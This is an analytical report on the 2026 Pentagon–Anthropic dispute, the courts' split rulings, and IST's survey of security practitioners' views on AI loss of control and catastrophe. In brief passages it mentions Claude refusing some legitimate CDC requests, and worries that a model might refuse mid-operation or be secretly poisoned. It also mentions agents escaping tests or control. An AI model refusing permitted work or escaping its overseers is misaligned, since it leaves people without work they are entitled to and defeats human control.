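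In September 2026 Trump began describing opposition to AI as a conspiracy that led back to China. That week the Justice Department warned that anyone whose public activity furthered a foreign power's goals must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning did not mention AI or any particular protest, but the journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, thought it was aimed at AI's opponents. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported that by November AI industry groups had spent months lobbying for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about American citizens.

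## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth accused its leaders of hiding behind effective altruism. Other critics of AI risk advocates had used similar language, but Hegseth could back it with the government's buying power. By December Anthropic had won in one court and lost in another, and the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to the company's competitors.

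### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The most detailed account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It draws on court filings and three months of emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research.

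The military's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the public one. Staff could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon attacks without a person's approval. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

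In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. In January Hegseth's AI strategy required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts, and the dispute became public. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

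Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

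Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted.

### Hegseth's statement and the designation

President Trump responded first, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to force the military into submission while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He wrote that its true aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and he mocked its "defective altruism".

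Hegseth then ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him this power. But more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

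The official justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, the next business day. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company two days earlier as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat, although officials do sometimes bargain with people they distrust.

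### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that when a supplier forbids a lawful use of its AI, it adds its own rule to those made by elected officials. Voters elect the people who make the law and command the armed forces and can remove them, but they cannot remove the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His argument applies even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, because the next supplier might want unwise ones.

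Michael gave an example of how such a veto might work. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack could hardly wait for the company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but if exceptions were granted by phone, Anthropic would still make the final decision.

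The Pentagon also had reason to worry that the model itself might refuse a legitimate request at a bad moment, since developers train models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the public version of Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody there appears to have suspected malice. But a refusal that only delays a health official could be fatal in combat, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it.

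Two appeals court judges took this risk seriously when they heard the case in May. Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

In his memorandum, Michael made a more serious accusation, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The evidence contradicted this, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model does not change by itself. To alter it, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government's lawyers did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin pointed out that many other software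 suppliers could do the same, so the government had to show that Anthropic was unusually likely to, and for this it relied on a loss of trust in the company.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reasons to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The arguments are much weaker reasons for a penalty that Congress designed to deal with sabotage.

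### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. The Pentagon's former testers have a similar worry. Hegseth could answer that his own staff should decide when a weapon is reliable, but this would be more convincing if he had not cut the office that tests weapons independently.

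Anthropic objects to mass domestic surveillance partly because it considers it a violation of fundamental rights, and partly because the law has gaps. Amodei told Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can buy people's location records from a data broker without a warrant. Analysts could never have studied such records for millions of people one by one, but an AI system could combine them with other data to build a profile of almost anybody. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this, and neither would Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, which bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance.

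The exceptions were narrower than some of Anthropic's admirers assumed. One commenter on *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company was "just saying the tech isn't reliable yet", not objecting to autonomous weapons on principle. Another, who lives outside the United States, noted that Anthropic had not ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners.

Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected a single government mission. This suggests that they had hindered the military little, which makes the severity of Hegseth's response harder to explain. But it doesn't address Thayer's objection to a supplier having the power to refuse, even if the supplier rarely uses that power.

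### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. Both cases began on March 9.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement provision that Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
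| First decision | Judge suspended the designation on March 26 | Judges refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by two votes to one |
| What followed | Ruling still in effect on September 25 | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

In the California case, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The law defines that risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

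She also found that officials had ignored their own procedures. The law requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

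Lin's most damaging finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk from the company grew when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also concluded that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before punishing it. She said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

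The D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same dispute. In April it had refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September Judges Katsas and Rao held that the department had "ample support" for its decision. They thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

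Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, a supplier that openly insists on its own limits is not a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law. In May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed her, so the judges did not simply divide by party.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws differ, and partly because they differed on how far to trust officials who say they are protecting national security. Lin examined what Hegseth and Michael had said and done, and concluded that their stated reasons were a pretext. The D.C. majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. Hegseth celebrated on X, writing "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk".

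Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warns that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

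### Moving the classified work

The Pentagon began moving its classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. On September 10 Michael told reporters that it had moved about 90 per cent of that work and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Work on Maven, a military data and targeting system that runs on Palantir's software, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok faster than either.

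He was defending his own decision, so his account of satisfied users needs some caution. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the difference mainly on GenAI.mil, which could not run the official's own agents or connect to an inbox. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which company has the better model.

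Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. A military with several suppliers can work around one that refuses a particular use, which makes the "veto" that Hegseth feared much less powerful. Using several suppliers could have removed most of the danger without a designation.

Other parts of the government kept working with the company. Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on April 17, six weeks after the designation, and the National Security Agency used the model. Lin took this as further evidence that officials did not really expect sabotage. They may also have distrusted the company but considered Mythos too useful to give up, though that would be a strange risk to take if they truly believed the company might sabotage its software.

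### Critics and Congress

Many people with military experience sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from former national security officials. Leon Panetta, who ran the Pentagon and the CIA under President Obama, filed one jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity also filed supporting briefs. Thayer's institute says it filed the only brief on the government's side.

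The imbalance doesn't reliably measure military opinion. Serving officers can hardly file a brief against their own secretary, and people who agreed with Hegseth had less reason to file one because the government's lawyers were already making their case. The signatories may also have had different reasons for signing. A retired general could support Anthropic because he distrusts autonomous weapons, or because he thinks companies will stop selling to the Pentagon if it punishes them for bargaining.

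Companies had the second worry. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They feared their members could face the same treatment without any findings or hearing. The associations had an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over its suppliers. Kat Duffy had made a related argument about foreign customers.

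In Congress, the critics included Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. Another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation.

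A law banning the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow would settle much of the dispute. The company could then accept "all lawful uses" without giving up either exception. The law would also address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives, because Congress would have set the limits. Hegseth would still lose some freedom of action, so his response to such a bill would help show whether he objected to the limits themselves or only to a company imposing them.

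### Attitudes to extinction and to outsiders

The dispute provides little evidence about what Pentagon officials think of existential risk. Neither exception concerned extinction or superintelligence, and someone who considers both ideas absurd could still object to a chatbot choosing targets. TNW's report that a top Pentagon official dismissed an Anthropic researcher's viral warning about AI is more direct evidence. Hegseth mentioned effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk, but he did so to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. He did not discuss the movement's beliefs or offer any evidence that it had written the company's terms.

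Michael made some of the same points as AI risk advocates. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon could not see inside them or rule out hidden biases. He concluded that the Pentagon should not trust the company that built the system, whereas advocates usually conclude that nobody should trust such a system with too much power.

The dispute reveals more about how officials treat outsiders who insist on safety limits. In private, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he became hostile when the company made them a condition of sale and defended them in public. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that it said included a "safety layer". Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the Pentagon was willing to work with a company that talked about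 safety, provided that officials kept the final say.

Party politics may also have played a part. Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting regulation, and for keeping its two limits. He wrote this on the day of the break and was hardly impartial, but Trump's "radical left" insult suggests he was at least partly right. A company with closer ties to the president might have kept the same limits and lost only the contract.

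Effective altruists disagreed about what to do next. One commenter on the forum had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a public relations problem with about half the American political spectrum, and thought celebrating Hegseth's attack would make it worse.

The penalties could also make experts less willing to speak. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology. Anthropic employees Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks still warned publicly about human extinction in September, so the government had not silenced the company's staff. A company that depends more on defence contracts might be more careful about speaking out.

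## What US security practitioners say in a confidential survey

Serving officials and defence contractors have good reasons not to say publicly how dangerous they think AI is, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave them another. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked 111 security practitioners for their views in confidence, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the answers on September 2. The median respondent expected AGI by 2032 and put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at one in three. But a majority put the chance of human extinction below 1 per cent, and respondents disagreed about whether to favour speed or safety.

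### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. They answered more than 70 questions, and IST offered each $150. The Future of Life Institute funded the work, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped with the questions and the analysis.

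About 87 per cent of respondents were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47 per cent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 per cent at the State Department, 33 per cent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 per cent in the intelligence agencies. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals. The published figures do not separate current employees from former ones.

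More than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. Technology or technology policy was a main area of expertise for 55 per cent, and defence for 35 per cent. The survey is therefore better evidence about people who advise on AI in the security field than about ordinary colonels or intelligence analysts.

### The threats they put first

Asked for the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72 per cent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to those systems tied at 39 per cent. Ceding agency is the passive kind of loss of control, which only some official definitions include.

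The most common fear about AI in military settings was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow, and 62 per cent put this in their top three. The 42 people who answered a separate set of questions on nuclear weapons mostly feared an accident. Of these, 62 per cent put a mistaken or ambiguous recommendation from an AI system in their top three risks, and the same share chose people trusting the system too readily under time pressure.

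They also expected a lot of good from AI. They most often cited cyber defence (78 per cent) and intelligence analysis (73 per cent) as uses that could benefit national security. When IST asked what AI could offer humanity, more than half mentioned health, about a third mentioned faster science, and one looked forward to "functionally infinite material abundance".

### Forecasts of AGI and loss of control

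The survey defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. This is a stricter test than matching people at most intellectual tasks, yet 63 per cent of respondents expected such a system by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035. The median forecast for when AGI would lead to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents thought it never would.

For each forecast, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of the event. Seventeen people gave dates that could not all be right, such as a 50 per cent chance by 2030 but a 10 per cent chance only by 2035. Two more had reversed the order. About one respondent in six made this kind of mistake, so the other probabilities in the survey are probably rough too.

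A vocal minority rejected the exercise. "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote. Others thought companies would keep changing the definitions to attract investment.

Respondents disagreed deeply about the chance of loss of control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, but a quarter of respondents put it at 15 per cent or less and another quarter at 75 per cent or more, with answers clustering towards the two ends. Still, 87 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance. Respondents also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

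It is unclear what event respondents thought they were predicting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it as AI operating "outside human control", which might include an agent that escapes from a test for a weekend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, adds that there would be "no way to regain it", which would make the event far more serious. The report's appendices do not include the questionnaire, so readers cannot check which wording respondents saw.

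Their other answers suggest that many had something milder in mind. When IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, only 26 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 40 per cent put it at 5 per cent or more. Most chose lower figures, often between 1 and 5 per cent. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

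Someone who gives loss of control a 33 per cent chance and a catastrophe a 3 per cent chance must think that at most about one loss of control in 11 would kill 10 million people by 2050. The figure would be lower if some of the 3 per cent came from terrorists or hostile states using AI.

The question format may explain part of the gap. Respondents could type in any number for loss of control, but chose from ranges for catastrophe. Several of those ranges were low, which may have led respondents to think a low answer was normal.

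### How 61 per cent can find the risk too high

The Institute for Security and Technology set out to measure policymakers' appetite for risk, among other things, in its *AI Risk Barometer*. It asked respondents how high a probability of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The idea of measuring acceptable risk came from Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who had to consider whether an atomic explosion might end in global disaster. The largest group of respondents, 35 per cent, set the limit below 1 per cent. Another 26 per cent would accept a probability of 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept 20 per cent or more. About a quarter were too uncertain to choose.

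The survey's most quoted result compares each respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with this limit. Of the respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit. A person can find even a small risk too high, so this result is consistent with only 26 per cent giving catastrophe a double-digit probability. An example with five invented respondents illustrates this.

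| Respondent | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest chance they would accept | Is the risk above their limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.5% | Yes |
| B | 3% | 0.5% | Yes |
| C | 7% | 0.5% | Yes |
| D | 0.5% | 2% | No |
| E | 15% | 25% | No |

Three of the five, or 60 per cent, think the risk is too high. Only E gives a double-digit probability, and E is willing to accept it. If all five halved their estimates, the result would still be 60 per cent. The statistic therefore depends heavily on how much risk people will tolerate, and is a poor measure of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

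Someone could easily set a limit below 1 per cent while still thinking that a catastrophe was very unlikely. A 1 per cent chance of 10 million deaths is equivalent, on average, to 100,000 deaths, and they might decide that leadership in AI doesn't justify that risk.

The 61 per cent is also based on only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it in a lower one. The 61 per cent combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31 per cent of the full sample. If everyone else in the sample had answered both questions and found the risk too high, the share would have been 80 per cent.

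Including the nine people who chose the same range both times is also questionable, because someone who chose 1 to 5 per cent might expect a risk of 2 per cent and accept 4. Without these nine, the share falls to 45 per cent. Yet according to the heading over this result in an appendix to the report, most experts place the risk "above" their threshold.

### Speed, safety and red lines

Many respondents found the risk too high, but only 32 per cent favoured safety over speed in AI development, while 38 per cent wanted a balance and 29 per cent favoured speed. Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, wrote in the foreword that the preferred balance was "already tilted toward caution", but the three-point gap between safety and speed amounts to about three people. The gap is clearer among those with strong views, with 12 per cent strongly prioritising safety and only 2 per cent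 speed. Pete Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment would probably have appealed to some of the 29 per cent who favoured speed, but not to most of the sample.

A question about which kind of AI respondents would prioritise produced stronger evidence of caution. The options differed in how general the AI's purpose was and how independently it acted. Just 10 per cent chose systems that were both general and highly autonomous, the combination the leading companies are pursuing. The other three combinations each drew between 22 and 28 per cent.

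Respondents agreed most about nuclear weapons. Nearly all (96 per cent) said that people, not AI, must make any decision to use them, and 89 per cent opposed letting AI autonomously control the systems that carry nuclear warnings and orders. Smaller majorities wanted to rule out autonomous cyber operations (67 per cent) and autonomous military action that might cause a war between states (70 per cent).

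Fewer respondents supported red lines for the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow. About 56 per cent would ban lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation, and 52 per cent would ban the use of AI in mass surveillance, the lowest figure for any of the proposals. IST had asked for red lines to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, so respondents who objected to surveillance on privacy grounds might not have chosen that ban. The results suggest that security practitioners were closer to Anthropic than to Hegseth on whether to limit these uses, but do not show whether they thought a supplier should impose the limits.

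Sixty-one per cent of respondents wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on weapons that use AI, and 10 per cent were opposed. But when respondents rated ways to prevent a catastrophe, they put international coordination last, below testing and technical safeguards.

One result on diplomacy looks doubtful. More than a third of respondents gave the lack of international norms for military AI the highest concern rating, but none gave that rating to any other diplomatic or geopolitical risk. With more than 100 respondents, this gap may reflect a fault in the questionnaire or the data.

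### Whether the government is ready

Respondents saw the government's institutions as a bigger weakness than its technology. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent chose the speed of response, 48 per cent laws and regulations, and 38 per cent coordination between government and companies.

Many also complained that officials lacked the expertise to check what AI companies told them, and said this would let companies shape policy for profit. JD Vance and Marc Andreessen had also warned of regulatory capture, but through safety rules, whereas these respondents feared that officials would believe companies' claims about what their products could do. They usually proposed that the government test AI systems independently, as the Pentagon's former testers had urged. AI risk advocates and people who think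 AI is overhyped both agree with this proposal, because a good test could prove either group wrong.

Respondents had little confidence that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. Of the 42 who answered IST's cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident and 28 per cent were somewhat confident. Nearly half said it depended entirely on how the system was built and set up.

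The written answers need to be read with more care than the percentages. They were optional, and the researchers used language models to look for themes before reading the answers themselves. In discussing the key findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that respondents "were clear" that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign of loss of control. In the detailed results, however, they attribute the concern about loss of control to "a smaller but insistent group" and report that comments about the lack of any framework for acting on identified risks were about as common.

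### How IST presented the results

IST made several mistakes when it summarised the survey for the public. The most serious was at the launch event, where Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But at least half of them thought it more likely that people would stay in control. The report does describe 5 per cent of respondents as "very confident", but about there being reliable warning signs before AGI.

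| What IST's staff or advisers said | Where | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents are "very confident" of loss of control within ten years | Launch event | The median probability was 33% |
| 33% expected loss of control within ten years | Press release | 33% was a probability, not a share of respondents |
| 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above their limit | Press release | This was 34 of the 56 people who answered both questions |
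| 93% favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cyber risks | Press release | 93% of 42 people wanted some standard, and 26% preferred mandatory federal rules across all sectors |
| Respondents nearly all thought AI could infer classified information | Press release | 87% thought it could infer sensitive information from open sources |
| 70% said AI already raises the risk of biological weapons, and 33% said it will within two to three years | Launch event | 33% said it already does and 37% said it will within two to three years, in a section that 25 people answered |

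The second mistake may be close to the truth. A quarter of respondents gave loss of control a probability of 75 per cent or more, and half gave 33 per cent or less, so between a quarter and a half thought it more likely than not. But most of the other errors make respondents sound more alarmed, or more united in favour of regulation, than they were.

Journalists repeated some of the results without these qualifications. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 57 per cent of respondents thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders, but did not mention that only 42 people answered the question. DiMolfetta (2026) was more careful in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, whose headline about loss of control matches the data.

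### How far to trust the sample

IST used a convenience sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for security practitioners in general. Shanahan and Reiner wrote that they chose the sample size to make sure the group was "not overly biased in either direction", but size does not prevent bias. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admitted in an appendix that they probably reached too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

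The results could depend heavily on who chose to reply. At most about 97 respondents gave loss of control a chance of 10 per cent or more. On the extreme assumption that none of the 239 people who did not reply to IST's invitation shared that view, the figure for everyone invited would be 28 per cent instead of 87.

The funder gives sceptics another reason to doubt the survey. When the project began in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which paid for it, was calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. While IST was still refining the questions, FLI started a campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley call FLI's work "AI doomerism", according to Dawn's *Left,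 right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Officials who agree with those critics may have ignored the survey invitation if they knew who the funder was.

IST had interests of its own. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which shares two authors with the survey, had already described warning signs of losing control, and IST had joined Leon Panetta in a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. People in IST's network may well share its concerns. They may also have been more guarded, or more eager to sound responsible, when answering an interviewer.

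The answers are some evidence against a strong bias towards the funder's position. A sample full of the funder's supporters would be unlikely to put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent, split almost evenly over speed and safety, or include people who dismissed AGI as hype. The paper also includes the results that did not help the funder's case and the procedures used to correct the data. The bias seems more likely to have affected how many respondents cared about AI risk than to have made them all think alike.

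The survey had other weaknesses. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top of a list. All respondents were based in the United States, so their answers may not reflect opinion in allied governments, where officials may worry more about depending on American AI.

The survey opened about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili was sure that incidents disclosed after it closed would have influenced the results. They probably would have increased concern about loss of control, though some respondents might have been reassured that people had stopped the agents. Respondents who answered in late June, after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, also knew more than those who answered in May, but the published results do not compare early and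 late replies.

### Other studies of officials and experts

Most of IST's respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent, while the median estimate among AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues was 5 per cent. Security practitioners may be less pessimistic than AI researchers, but the researchers' question also covered severe disempowerment, which people could survive.

A group at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The group set a lower threshold for catastrophe than IST did, so its results, which sound much more alarming, are not directly comparable. It counted any event that killed more than a million people or cost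 more than $100 billion, which could include a cyberattack that killed nobody, while IST asked about more than 10 million deaths.

In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Only 32 per cent of IST's respondents favoured safety over speed, but they could also choose a balance between the two, and 38 per cent did.

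Studies of officials tend to cover more practical matters. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 200 federal employees who make or influence IT decisions. The survey was designed to measure how agencies use and supervise AI in cybersecurity, so it is more informative about adoption than about fear of catastrophe.

Exercises can show how officials behave when they have to make a decision. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) brought together 60 senior officials, technical experts and campaigners to work through scenarios about AI in nuclear command systems, according to its *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields*. IST drew on simulation exercises for its survey, so the survey and the exercises are not fully independent. In a larger wargame, published in 2024 as *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a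 fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare their decisions with those of language models. They found that the models could be more aggressive, which is a reason for caution about using them in a crisis, but the study did not measure what the experts thought of AI.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, studied attitudes more directly by surveying officers at American war colleges. He reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that officers could support using AI-enabled weapons they did not fully trust. Similarly, some of IST's respondents may consider the risk of catastrophe too high and still want the United States to build the technology before China does.

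## What legislators, staff and local officials say

Surveys of legislators, their aides and local officials have found widespread concern about AI and majority support for some kind of regulation, with Republicans keener than Democrats on light rules. Unlike IST's survey of security practitioners, none of these surveys has published a figure for how many respondents fear human extinction. The only evidence of this kind that covers a whole legislature comes from scoring members of the US Congress on their public records, and the results depend heavily on the graders' methods.

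### The surveys of 2021 to 2023

YouGov polled 108 British MPs online between May 3 and 31, 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 per cent of them felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. So at least 21 per cent were optimistic without feeling they understood this. The sample reflected the make-up of the House of Commons, but even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine points.

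These figures are out of date. Many of the MPs probably answered before the extinction statement appeared on May 30, and the 2024 election then replaced about half of the Commons. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 parliamentarians back ControlAI's campaign, but a list of supporters does not show what other parliamentarians think.

In December 2021 Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to all 7,355 American state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, and 129 offices replied, or about 2 per cent. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. Nearly everyone (96 per cent) supported "careful management" of AI, a phrase few people would oppose. A more informative result is that 73 per cent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern when the other option was that they would be easy enough to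 address. About two-thirds also thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait.

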